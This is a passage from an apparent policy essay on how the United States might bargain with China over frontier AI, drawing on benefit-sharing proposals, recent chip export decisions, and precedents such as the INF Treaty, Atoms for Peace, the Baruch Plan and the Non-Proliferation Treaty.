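The strongest case for holding out is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union had begun to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could hit any city in Western Europe. In 1981 Reagan proposed that neither side have such missiles, although the United States had none in Europe yet. In 1982 the American negotiator Paul Nitze and his Soviet counterpart privately worked out a compromise that allowed each side 75 launchers in Europe, but both governments turned it down.

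American missiles began to arrive in Europe in late 1983, and the Soviets walked out of the talks. Four years later they agreed to more than Reagan had first asked for. The treaty banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres worldwide. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. If Reagan had accepted the 1982 compromise, the Soviet Union would have kept SS-20 missiles. Bell, who had been so critical of the 1950s, admired Reagan's timing. In Wesley's summary of her view, Reagan used the West's growing momentum "without over-playing it".

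Reagan did not postpone the offer, however. In December 1979, NATO had announced a single decision to deploy the missiles and negotiate to limit them. Reagan named his terms two years before the first missiles arrived, so Moscow knew throughout the build-up what would end it. Under Aschenbrenner's plan, by contrast, the leader makes its offer only after the outcome is clear. The INF Treaty is good evidence for building up strength and refusing a poor compromise, but much weaker evidence for keeping silent about terms.

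Historians also dispute how much of the result was due to Reagan's strength. His admirers argue that the new missiles and his plans for missile defence convinced Moscow that it could not win an arms race. Others give more credit to Gorbachev, who wanted to spend less on weapons and thought security had to be mutual, and to Reagan's more conciliatory tone from January 1984. Three Soviet leaders died between the rejected compromise of 1982 and Gorbachev's rise to power in March 1985, and nobody in Washington could have counted on a successor like him.

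The wait was also dangerous. In 1983 Soviet intelligence officers were looking for signs of a surprise nuclear attack, and a NATO exercise that November may have alarmed some of them. Historians disagree about how close the two sides came to war. Reagan's success doesn't show that the risk was small, because a leader whose delay carries a 30 percent risk of war will still get the better deal seven times out of ten.

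Aschenbrenner gives another reason not to rely too heavily on this precedent. He argues that arms control in the 1980s was stable because each superpower kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could gain a decisive advantage by cheating. He thinks an AI treaty would lack this protection, because a few months of secret progress might be decisive. The deal he proposes would address this by leaving the United States so far ahead that China could not catch up by cheating. But China's safety would then depend on American goodwill, whereas the Soviet Union could sign the INF Treaty knowing that it could still destroy the United States.

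NATO's approach in 1979 may be easier to copy than Reagan's result. Washington could publish its terms for a deal on AI now and keep building until China accepted them. Doing so would be politically damaging at home and might make it hard to ask for more later. A 2026 Carnegie Endowment essay suggests a more modest start: because binding agreements are probably out of reach for now, each country would reduce AI risks for its own reasons while the two governments keep talking. Such talks would postpone the main bargain, but they might help persuade Beijing that one was still possible.

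## Offering rivals a share of the benefits

A bargain with Beijing would have to offer China's leaders something they value more than their own frontier AI programme. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) divides what a leading state could share into the resources for making AI (chips, data, skilled people and training methods), access to finished systems, and money. An offer could also include medicines and other products that AI helps to invent. The leading state will care most about how easily it can withdraw each benefit and how much that benefit would help a rival build frontier AI.

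| Benefit | How easily the leader can withdraw it | How far it helps a rival build frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored access to a model on the leader's servers | At once | Somewhat, because the rival can train its own models on the answers |
| Rented computing power in the leader's data centres | At once | A great deal, if nobody checks what the rival trains |
| Yearly payments | At the next payment | Somewhat, if chips and engineers are for sale |
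| Medicines and other finished products | When the rival's stocks run out | Very little |
| Chips on the rival's soil | Only by stopping spare parts and new deliveries | A great deal |
| Recipes for medicines | Never | Very little |
| A copy of a finished model | Never | A great deal |
| Training methods | Never | Most of all |

Most benefits that a leader can't take back would also help a rival catch up. Recipes for medicines are the main exception. If the United States gave China the recipe for a new cancer drug, Chinese factories could keep making it whatever Washington did later, but the recipe wouldn't bring China any closer to superintelligence.

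The leader may also want its rival to have some things because the leader itself would benefit. During the Cold War, the United States shared information about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, and Rendall and colleagues compare this to sharing methods for keeping AI under control. The United States also gives China tracking data to prevent satellite collisions. Because the leader would gain from such gifts anyway, it can't expect to get much in return for them.

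### Payment and reassurance

A leader can offer a state benefits in return for accepting limits, and stop providing them if the state breaks those limits. It can also share benefits to make a rival less afraid of coming second, so that the rival takes fewer risks to avoid it.

Suppose a rival values winning the race at 100 and losing it at 0. Skipping safety tests could raise its chance of winning by 20 percentage points, which is worth 20 to it. It counts the added danger of an accident as a loss of 15, so it skips the tests. If the leader promises benefits worth 50 to whoever comes second, winning is only 50 better than losing. The added chance of winning is then worth 10, so the rival runs the tests. But if the rival sees only a 40 percent chance that the leader will keep the promise, it values second place at 20 and the added chance of winning at 16, so it skips the tests again.

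The kind of benefit matters as well. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which sharing technology makes a race more intense, because it brings the weaker side close enough to win. In the example, if shared technology meant that skipping the tests raised the rival's chance of winning by 40 points instead of 20, skipping them would be worth 20 to the rival even if it fully trusted the promise. Offering payment instead gives states a reason to start AI programmes if they expect to be rewarded for closing them.

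Bargaining with some benefits may also be morally wrong. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They contrast the three-point seat belt, whose patent Volvo opened to other carmakers, with obstetric forceps, which a family of London surgeons kept secret for more than three generations while women and babies died. If they are right, a leading state should not withhold a cure from Chinese patients until their government closes its AI programme. Their argument from human rights is strongest for essentials such as medicine and weakens once people's basic needs are met. A leading state could therefore accept the argument and still bargain. It could share medicines unconditionally, which would also reassure rivals, and offer computing power and access to models in exchange for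 concessions.

### Chips for Peace and the entente

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits, especially with poorer countries, and keep chips and cloud computing from non-members. The benefits would compensate members for the cost of regulation, and the export controls would prevent non-members from undercutting them. Recipients would help design these benefits, which might include cheap access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing power, training or cash. A member that broke the rules could lose access to both chips and models.

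The plan relies on control of the chip supply chain. O'Keefe says the United States and its allies contribute more than 90 percent of the chain's value. He leaves open whether non-democracies could join. Exclusion is a serious threat to China, although Beijing has spent years preparing for it. O'Keefe warns that a recipient might leave the agreement and keep the chips and models it had received.

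*Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's October 2024 essay, proposes a more combative use of the benefits. He wants a coalition of democracies, an "entente", to secure its chip supply, build AI quickly and slow its adversaries down. It would use military superiority as a stick and, as a carrot, offer a share of the benefits to a growing group of countries in return for supporting its strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei expects the isolated adversaries to eventually find themselves better off if they "give up competing with democracies", take the same benefits and avoid fighting a stronger opponent.

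O'Keefe asks states to accept safety rules, while Amodei asks for political support and hopes for political change inside rival states. China's Communist Party would find Amodei's terms much harder to accept, because it would have to stop competing with a coalition that wanted its system to disappear. China would also receive the offer last, when it had the least to bargain with.

Dennis and colleagues say less about rivals than about poorer countries and partners. They suggest that an extremely dominant United States might offer competitors restricted and conditional benefits, to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests would survive. But money and medicines would not change the balance of power, and Beijing would be giving up a source of power, so it might want power in return, such as its own copy of the best model or a veto over how Washington used it.

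### Atoms for Peace

O'Keefe and Amodei both compare their offers to Atoms for Peace, which President Dwight Eisenhower announced at the United Nations on December 8, 1953. He proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to a new international agency, which would distribute it for electricity, medicine and farming.

The United States began sharing nuclear technology without waiting for the agency. Congress changed the law in 1954 to allow nuclear cooperation with other countries, and within a few years the United States had signed agreements with about 40 of them. It supplied research reactors and the enriched uranium to run them, trained foreign scientists and published research it had kept secret. In return, recipients promised to use what they received only for peaceful purposes and to allow inspections. The broader promise not to build a bomb by any means came only with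 the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957, after negotiations that included the Soviet Union. Its task was to spread peaceful nuclear technology and inspect how it was used. Eisenhower's uranium bank achieved little, because countries could get uranium directly from the United States, but the agency's inspections expanded. In the 1960s the United States began having the agency check compliance with its own nuclear agreements. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, and her co-author credit Eisenhower's programme with helping to create the IAEA and the norms of nuclear cooperation, but say it also sped up the spread of nuclear weapons in some cases.

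How much civilian nuclear aid has helped spread weapons is disputed. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced military threats. Even training scientists raised the risk. India, the best-known case, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. Fuhrmann's later book, as summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, adds the cases of American help to Iran before 1979 and Soviet help to Libya.

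Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues replied in the same journal (*Correspondence*, 2010). In his own research, Matthew Kroenig blames a narrower kind of help, such as plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, rather than ordinary reactors. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for civilian help. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Nicholas Miller finds that countries with nuclear power programmes have not been significantly more likely to seek or build weapons. Such a programme gives a country useful skills, but it also makes a secret weapons project easier to detect and sanctions more painful. Hymans goes further in a study of Yugoslavia, arguing that foreign cooperation weakened Marshal Tito's bomb project by helping its scientists leave for better jobs abroad.

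Most countries that received nuclear help never built a bomb, and the most dangerous help was the kind that let a country make its own bomb material. Nuclear suppliers can tell where that danger begins, because most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while weapons usually need about 90 percent. Hatz and her co-author point out that AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade material. The chips that run a hospital's model can also run a hacking model. Hatz and her co-author prefer to define the danger by what a system can do, and to let development continue until tests find a capability that states have agreed to treat as dangerous.

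Atoms for Peace is also better evidence about partners than about rivals. In a separate study of the same agreements, Fuhrmann found that suppliers used nuclear help to strengthen their allies, the enemies of their enemies and, if they were democracies, other democracies. According to Cleary's *Persuading countries to forgo nuclear fuel making*, the United Arab Emirates in 2009 and later Taiwan accepted stricter terms, agreeing not to make nuclear fuel in return for American cooperation. Both relied on American protection, and neither had a fuel industry to close. China, by contrast, has a large AI industry and doesn't depend on the United States for its defence.

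### The danger of depending on the leader

China has received such an offer before. In the 1950s the Soviet Union helped it build a nuclear industry, and in October 1957 promised it a sample atomic bomb. In June 1959 Moscow wrote that it would not send the bomb, and a year later it withdrew its experts. China lost trust in Moscow but kept the knowledge it had gained. It named its bomb project 596, after the year and month of the letter, and tested the bomb in 1964.

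India had a similar experience with American fuel. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply India's Tarapur power station for 30 years, and India built the station on that basis. The United States had good reason to change its terms after India's nuclear test, and in 1978 Congress passed a law that required recipients to open all their nuclear sites to inspection. India refused, American deliveries ended, and France took over the supply in 1982.

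Access to AI could create deeper dependence, because states may come to rely on it for much of their economy and public services. China could tolerate losing American models that produced 2 percent of its output, but if they produced 20 percent, the United States could threaten it with a depression. A more useful offer would therefore let the leader demand more later. Dennis and colleagues add that a leader might first restrict ordinary trade in AI and then present lifting those restrictions as a benefit.

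Promises of money are also easy to break. For decades rich countries have had a United Nations target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid, and Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 passed it in 2023. In 2025 the Trump administration closed USAID, the main American aid agency.

A leader can avoid creating this dependence by handing over chips or models permanently. But the recipient can then use them to catch up, and the leader gives up part of the lead that made its offer attractive.

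### American access since 2025

Recent American decisions are some evidence of how long other countries' access to American AI might last. In January 2025 Joe Biden's officials issued a rule that let 18 close allies buy advanced chips almost freely, barred China and other adversaries, and set limits for everyone else, including Poland, Israel and India. Trump's officials withdrew it in May, two days before companies had to comply. An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) advised the Trump administration to keep some system of tiers, with better terms for Poland, Israel and India, and to use chips as leverage over states that both Washington and Beijing were courting.

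In July Trump ordered a programme to export complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications, partly to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. CNAS (2025) suggested offering useful applications abroad to reduce demand for "sovereign frontier compute", meaning a country's own computing power for the most advanced AI. It also called for safeguards to keep the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States in computing power. That November the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips to a company in each country. These partners got generous access, but they could also see that influential Americans did not want it to make them independent.

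The terms for China changed more often. In April 2025 Washington stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. In July it reversed the decision, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 in return for 25 percent. In November 2026 his officials tightened the rules on Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres.

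Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the July 2025 decision was meant to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Two weeks later, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to answer questions about possible back doors in the H20. The regulators' pressure on companies not to buy the chip may reflect distrust, but Beijing also wanted customers for Chinese chipmakers.

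Access may last longer if it serves commercial interests than if it depends on generosity. The April ban left Nvidia with a loss of about $4.5 billion on unsold chips, and the company lobbied hard against it. The government still imposed the ban, but dropped it within three months. Beijing might therefore put more trust in a sale that enriches American companies than in a gift, though it has also seen a president reopen the terms whenever he wanted something.

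### What it would cost to make access last

One remedy is a stockpile that the leader doesn't control. In 2019 the IAEA finished filling a store in Kazakhstan with 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough for one large reactor. A member state can buy from it if its normal supply fails for political reasons. The store cost about $150 million, far less than a nuclear programme. China could likewise keep reserves of medicines and spare parts. It would have to hold any money where the leader couldn't freeze it, as Western governments did with about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022.

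Stockpiling AI is harder because models become outdated. If the leader's systems double in capability every year, a copy that China received five years earlier would be 1/32 as capable as the newest one. China would have a permanent right to the old model but would depend on Washington for new ones.

The leader could also put its model on secure chips in the recipient's own data centres. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe chips with a tamper-resistant casing and an extra processor that enforces agreed rules. China could use such chips to run an American model privately, without Washington being able to switch it off, but could not copy the model out or remove its safeguards. The leader would avoid much of the usual choice between offering access that it can cut off and handing over technology that the rival can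 keep and build on.

Both governments would have to trust the chips, however. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards, and Chinese engineers would look for a similar weakness in the chips. They suggest that each side could build its own version of the extra processor and that the chip would work only if the two versions agreed. The leader would worry more about leaks. Testing one chip in every thousand would catch a batch of 1,000 compromised chips 63 percent of the time but a single compromised chip only 0.1 percent of the time, and one might be enough to extract the model. If China's questions to the model were private, China could also use the answers to train its own model, unless the agreement covered the chips it used for training.

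States could also own the AI jointly. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would develop or acquire AI systems and distribute them to underserved countries. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a single international project and a moratorium on advanced AI everywhere else. The project's members would share the benefits and have some influence over the work. The United States would have to give up sole control of the best AI, which makes up most of its lead.

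Owning a share does not guarantee delivery either. In the 1970s Iran lent $1 billion to help build a French uranium enrichment plant and acquired an indirect share of about 10 percent in Eurodif, the company that ran it. After the 1979 revolution Iran and France disputed the contract, and Iran never received any enriched uranium. Iranian officials later cited this as a reason to enrich uranium at home. For China, a share in a data centre in Texas would carry the same risk. A share in one on Chinese soil would be safer for Beijing, but Washington would then have to worry that China might seize the data centre.

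Another remedy would let the rival keep some means of responding to a broken promise. China could suspend its frontier programme instead of dismantling it, and restart it if American deliveries stopped. It could also keep its control of rare earths, so that each country depended on the other. Washington would lose less by accepting this than by sharing its best models. But the threat to restart would weaken as the American lead grew, and rare earths protect China only while the United States can't replace them. Washington would therefore have to slow its own AI development or keep sharing enough technology for China to stay close behind.

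## Why states refused second-class status in nuclear bargains

A deal that left China permanently behind in AI would require it to accept a lower rank in the world, whatever it received in return. Governments have faced similar demands over nuclear weapons since 1946, and many of their private papers are now public. Most states accepted. The political scientist Philipp Bleek counts 31 countries that at least explored building a bomb, of which 17 set up a programme to build one and ten succeeded.

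For the United States and China, the closest precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the only state with atomic bombs asked its main rival to stay without them. The plan failed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 has done much better, but it is a less close precedent because the two strongest rivals wrote it together and asked weaker states to accept a lower status than either of them.

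### The Baruch Plan

The American offer began as a report that a group of advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wrote for the State Department in March 1946. They thought inspectors alone could not stop a determined government from cheating, so they proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread the plants among several countries, so that if the arrangement collapsed, no state would be far behind the others.

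Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the offer to the UN's atomic energy commission. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech of June 14, Baruch kept the authority and the spreading of plants but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. No state could use its Security Council veto to escape that punishment. The United States would hand over information and facilities in stages. It would not stop making bombs or dispose of its existing ones until the whole control system was working.

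The order of the stages favoured Washington. An early step was a survey of uranium deposits, including Soviet ones, and the United States could see the results and then leave, having given up very little. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes this as a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets had only two cards, secrecy about their uranium and secrecy about their research, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

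Suppose that Moscow would lose 30 units of value by opening its mines and laboratories and gain 50 from a world without American bombs. Because Moscow must act first, it can expect to benefit only if it sees more than a 60 percent chance that Washington will then give up its bombs. Washington could have raised those odds by halting bomb production during the talks. Instead, it tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll within six weeks of Baruch's speech. Baruch saw the same problem from the American side, and said that before a country gives up a winning weapon, "it must have more than words to reassure it".

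Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded five days later with a plan that reversed the order of the stages. All states would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and only then discuss how to verify compliance. Each government would punish violations under its own laws. This plan was as one-sided as Baruch's, because the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check that Moscow was not building a bomb. Gromyko later rejected Baruch's proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts", according to the US Energy Department history published by OSTI.

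Baruch made removing the veto his central issue, though doing so would have made little practical difference. As Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out, if a state broke the treaty and began making bombs, the others could go to war with it whatever the UN's rules. The veto protected Moscow in an organisation where the United States and its friends had most of the votes. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected the United States to control the new authority in practice.

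Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure of international control was "overdetermined": any of several causes would have been enough. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build his own bomb. Many American officials supported international control only on terms that required them to give up nothing, and expected their monopoly to last for years. Inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington would also have revealed the locations of Soviet plants to American bombers. They can imagine success only if 1946 had been very different, for instance if Stalin had died the year before or if the two sides had been equal in both atomic and conventional forces.

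The Soviet position shifted a little in November 1946, when Stalin let his foreign minister propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies, according to cables cited in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The concession may have been for show, since Skobeltsyn had warned a few weeks earlier that Moscow looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. By then American officials had stopped expecting an agreement. In December the UN commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept them from going further.

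Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. If so, better stages would not have saved the plan, but they would have tested Stalin's intentions while giving up little. Neither government tried this. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that, for superintelligence, partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly.

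### China and France

In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, in space and under water. Together they had already carried out hundreds of tests and could continue underground, while China had not yet tested a weapon. John F. Kennedy wanted the ban partly to hinder China. He told his negotiator to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would consider joint action against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev was not interested.

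China replied within a week, calling for every country to renounce nuclear weapons completely, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's online summary, *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*. As first steps, it wanted all foreign military bases closed and a nuclear-free zone covering China, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States. Washington and Moscow were never going to accept this. Like Gromyko's plan, the proposal let a state without the bomb demand equality through universal disarmament while it worked towards equality by building its own weapons.

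China tested its first bomb on October 16, 1964. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964) gives security as the main reason, citing American submarines with nuclear missiles in the Taiwan Strait and elsewhere. It calls the test ban a "big fraud" meant to preserve a monopoly. It is also unusually frank about rank: "They have it and you don't, and so they are very haughty." China promised in the same statement never to use nuclear weapons first.

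This propaganda expressed a real fear. Dwight Eisenhower's government had hinted at using nuclear weapons against China during the Korean War and again in the Taiwan crisis of 1954–55, and Mao Zedong approved China's nuclear programme in January 1955. Status and security are hard to separate here because Chinese leaders thought American haughtiness made the threats possible.

France already had an American guarantee, so its case weakens the hope that protection will make second place acceptable. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961) records Charles de Gaulle explaining his doubts to Kennedy in Paris that year. He said the American promise to defend Europe was easy to believe when only the United States had the bomb. Now that the Soviet Union could destroy American cities, he expected the United States to use nuclear weapons only if it felt its own territory was directly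 threatened. Kennedy replied that the defence of Europe and of the United States were the same thing. De Gaulle answered, "Since you say so, Mr. President, I believe you," and then asked whether one could be certain.

Kennedy made the good objection that if France doubted the American guarantee, Germany would have just as much reason to doubt a French one, and so on without end. De Gaulle could only reply that the Rhine was much narrower than the Atlantic.

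De Gaulle also had a domestic motive. Some of his generals had rebelled that April, partly, he thought, because they had grown used to serving under NATO's command instead of their own government's. He told Kennedy that the French would not obey a state they did not see as responsible for defending them.

In December 1962 the United States offered France Polaris missiles if it joined a common NATO nuclear force. Britain had accepted similar terms, keeping the right to withdraw its weapons in an emergency. At a press conference the next month, de Gaulle doubted that anyone could withdraw weapons from a shared force in the middle of a nuclear war (reprinted in von Merkatz, 1964, *Political union of Europe*). He did not mind that France's own force would be tiny beside the American and Soviet ones, because it could still kill millions of people in seconds, which would make any attacker hesitate.

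France had other reasons to build a bomb besides distrust of the American guarantee. French officials began secret work on one in 1954, when few Soviet weapons could reach the United States. Their resolve hardened after the Suez crisis of 1956, when Washington forced France and Britain to withdraw from Egypt. The United States then helped Britain to build nuclear weapons but not France. De Gaulle inherited the programme and gave it a clear strategic argument.

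### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

By the mid-1960s Washington and Moscow both feared that the next nuclear state might be West Germany, India or Japan. They drafted most of the treaty between them and opened it for signature in July 1968. Five of its articles contain the core of the bargain:

- Under Article I, states with nuclear weapons may not transfer them to anyone or help a state without them to make or acquire any.
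- Under Article II, all other members may not make or acquire nuclear weapons.
- Article IV gives every member an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits those able to help to do so, which extended the promise of Atoms for Peace.
- Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, with no deadline.
- Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967.

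China qualified as a nuclear-weapon state because it tested its first device a little over two years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff of 1 January 1967. India, which exploded its first device in 1974, could join only as a state without nuclear weapons. The treaty has no procedure for moving a country from one category to the other, so its status depends permanently on whether it had exploded a device before the cutoff.

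Critics call the treaty discriminatory because of its unequal duties as well as its cutoff date. Members without nuclear weapons took on an immediate and precise duty not to acquire them, and Article III requires these members to admit international inspectors. The nuclear-weapon states must negotiate on disarmament under Article VI, but it is hard to tell when they have failed to do so. The world had somewhat under 40,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty opened for signature in 1968 and about 70,000 in 1986. It has about 12,000 now, though the end of the Cold War contributed more to the fall than Article VI did.

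The treaty's defenders answer that most members gain even if the nuclear powers never disarm. Sweden is safer if Germany has no bomb, and Japan is safer if South Korea has none. In 1968, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would have signed a treaty that banned nuclear weapons for every state.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was originally to run for 25 years, after which its members would decide whether to renew it. This gave the states without nuclear weapons their one source of leverage. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, in return for a set of principles and regular reviews. The states without weapons could still complain about slow disarmament, but they could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse.

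### India, Pakistan and North Korea

India abstained when the UN General Assembly endorsed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4. Its government gave its fullest explanation after the nuclear tests of May 1998, in a paper titled *Evolution of India's Nuclear Policy*. *Evolution of India's Nuclear Policy* says that India proposed in 1965 that nuclear states give up their weapons if others refrained from building any, but that the treaty dropped that balance. India then asked the major powers for security guarantees against its nuclear-armed neighbour, which they felt unable to give. The paper says this was "when and why India made clear its inability to sign the NPT."

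Government files show more calculation behind India's refusal. *NPT@50*, by a researcher at IDSA, India's main defence institute, finds that the cabinet had decided to stay out of the treaty before it saw the final draft. In April 1968 M. A. Husain, India's chief disarmament negotiator, advised against making too much of the Chinese threat, because the nuclear powers might respond with more security assurances and the Indian public with more demands for a bomb. A committee of senior officials told India's diplomats to vote for stronger disarmament clauses but say that they did not go far enough. Husain privately thought disarmament hardly belonged in a treaty about the spread of weapons, but he wanted to keep using the argument.

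Indian officials cared most about keeping the option of a bomb while China, outside the treaty, built up its arsenal, so no improvement that Washington and Moscow might have offered in 1968 would have brought India in, even one that met its public objections. India may have sincerely wanted security guarantees when it sent an envoy to Moscow, Washington and London in April 1967 to ask for them, and may have stopped wanting them after he came home without any.

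India called its 1974 test a peaceful nuclear explosion, the kind engineers might use to dig canals. In 1998 it tested five weapons and declared itself a nuclear-weapon state. The government's paper claims this status as "India's due, the right of one-sixth of human-kind". Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, made the same case to Americans in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), arguing that the old nuclear regime let five powers keep the bomb while they preached disarmament to everyone else, and that India had a nuclear-armed neighbour on each side.

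Observers disagree about how much of this was about security. A critic in the magazine Himal argued that India was safer in 1998 than ten years before because its relations with China had improved. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* finds two causes: a new agreement among Indian leaders that nuclear weapons were essential to security, and a widespread public desire for international recognition. Party politics also influenced the timing. The Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party, which had long wanted the bomb, came to power in March and tested in May.

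After refusing to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, India faced decades of restrictions on nuclear trade and a round of sanctions in 1998. Then in 2005 George W. Bush offered it civilian nuclear cooperation, and in 2008 the main nuclear exporters exempted it from their usual rules. India now has many of the benefits of Article IV, which covers peaceful nuclear energy, without the duty in Article II to forgo nuclear weapons. Any state considering refusing an AI treaty can see that refusal worked for a country the United States later needed.

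Pakistan refused to join the treaty, but its leaders said for years that they would join if India did. They had started a bomb programme in 1972, weeks after India helped East Pakistan break away as Bangladesh. After India's 1998 tests, Bill Clinton phoned Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif several times and offered him aid and fighter jets if Pakistan did not test. Sharif, under great pressure at home, tested on May 28. Frontline's *From nuclear adventurism to appeasement* quotes him as saying that "reckless" Indian actions had forced Pakistan to act. The Indian prime minister said the same day that Pakistan's secret preparations had forced India to act.

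North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 as a state without nuclear weapons, but soon hid plutonium from inspectors. When the inspectors asked to see two suspicious sites in 1993, North Korea gave the three months' notice of withdrawal that Article X requires, then suspended the withdrawal a day before it took effect. Under a 1994 deal, it froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The reactors fell years behind schedule. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

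The United States and North Korea had each broken or delayed parts of their 1994 deal, so each could call its own conduct a response to the other's. North Korea had also lost its Soviet protector and fallen far behind South Korea economically. No status under the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have solved these problems.

### States that accepted

Some states that accepted second-class status also resented it. Konrad Adenauer, the retired West German chancellor, called the draft Non-Proliferation Treaty "the Morgenthau Plan squared", after a wartime American proposal to strip Germany of its industry. Franz Josef Strauss, the finance minister, called it a new Versailles "of cosmic dimensions". Willy Brandt's government still signed the treaty in November 1969, and West Germany ratified it in 1975.

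West Germany was less able to refuse than France. In 1954 it had promised not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, as one of the conditions for joining NATO, and it relied on more than 200,000 American soldiers for defense against the Soviet army. Gene Gerzhoy, who studied the case in American and German archives, finds that Washington used this dependence by making clear that West Germany could lose American protection if it kept its nuclear option open. The Americans also gave West Germany a seat in a NATO group that planned how the alliance might use nuclear weapons. Brandt also wanted to sign to improve relations with Moscow.

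After China's test in 1964, Prime Minister Eisaku Sato of Japan told the American ambassador that it was only common sense for Japan to have nuclear weapons if others did. Lyndon Johnson assured him in January 1965 that the United States would defend Japan. Secret studies for Sato's government later concluded that a Japanese bomb would alarm the country's neighbours and make it less safe. Japan signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 but ratified it only in 1976, after winning inspection terms as good as Western Europe's. It also insisted on keeping the right to extract plutonium, and with it the ability to make a bomb. It now owns about 44 tonnes of plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France.

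Sweden had no ally and no seat in any planning group. Its scientists began work on a bomb in 1945 and by the late 1950s were within several years of building one. The armed forces then realised that a bomb would take money from aircraft and ships. Members of the governing Social Democratic Party, especially its women's federation, campaigned against it, and many officers assumed that the United States would help in a war with the Soviet Union anyway. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. The decision was largely its own, which may be why hardly any Swedish government since has had to defend it against charges of surrender.

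The United States pressed South Korea harder. President Park Chung-hee began a weapons programme in the early 1970s, when Richard Nixon withdrew about 20,000 American soldiers from the country. In 1975 Park ratified the treaty but kept negotiating to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium. American officials warned him that he was risking the entire security relationship and loans for power reactors, and he cancelled the purchase in early 1976. Yet in a survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs published in 2022, 71 percent of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons.

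### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian territory, more than Britain, France and China had combined. Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Ukrainian engineers had built many of the missiles and could probably have found a way around the codes eventually, but the warheads would have needed maintenance that Ukraine could not yet provide. Ukraine's economy was collapsing, and Washington and Moscow both made clear that a nuclear Ukraine would be isolated.

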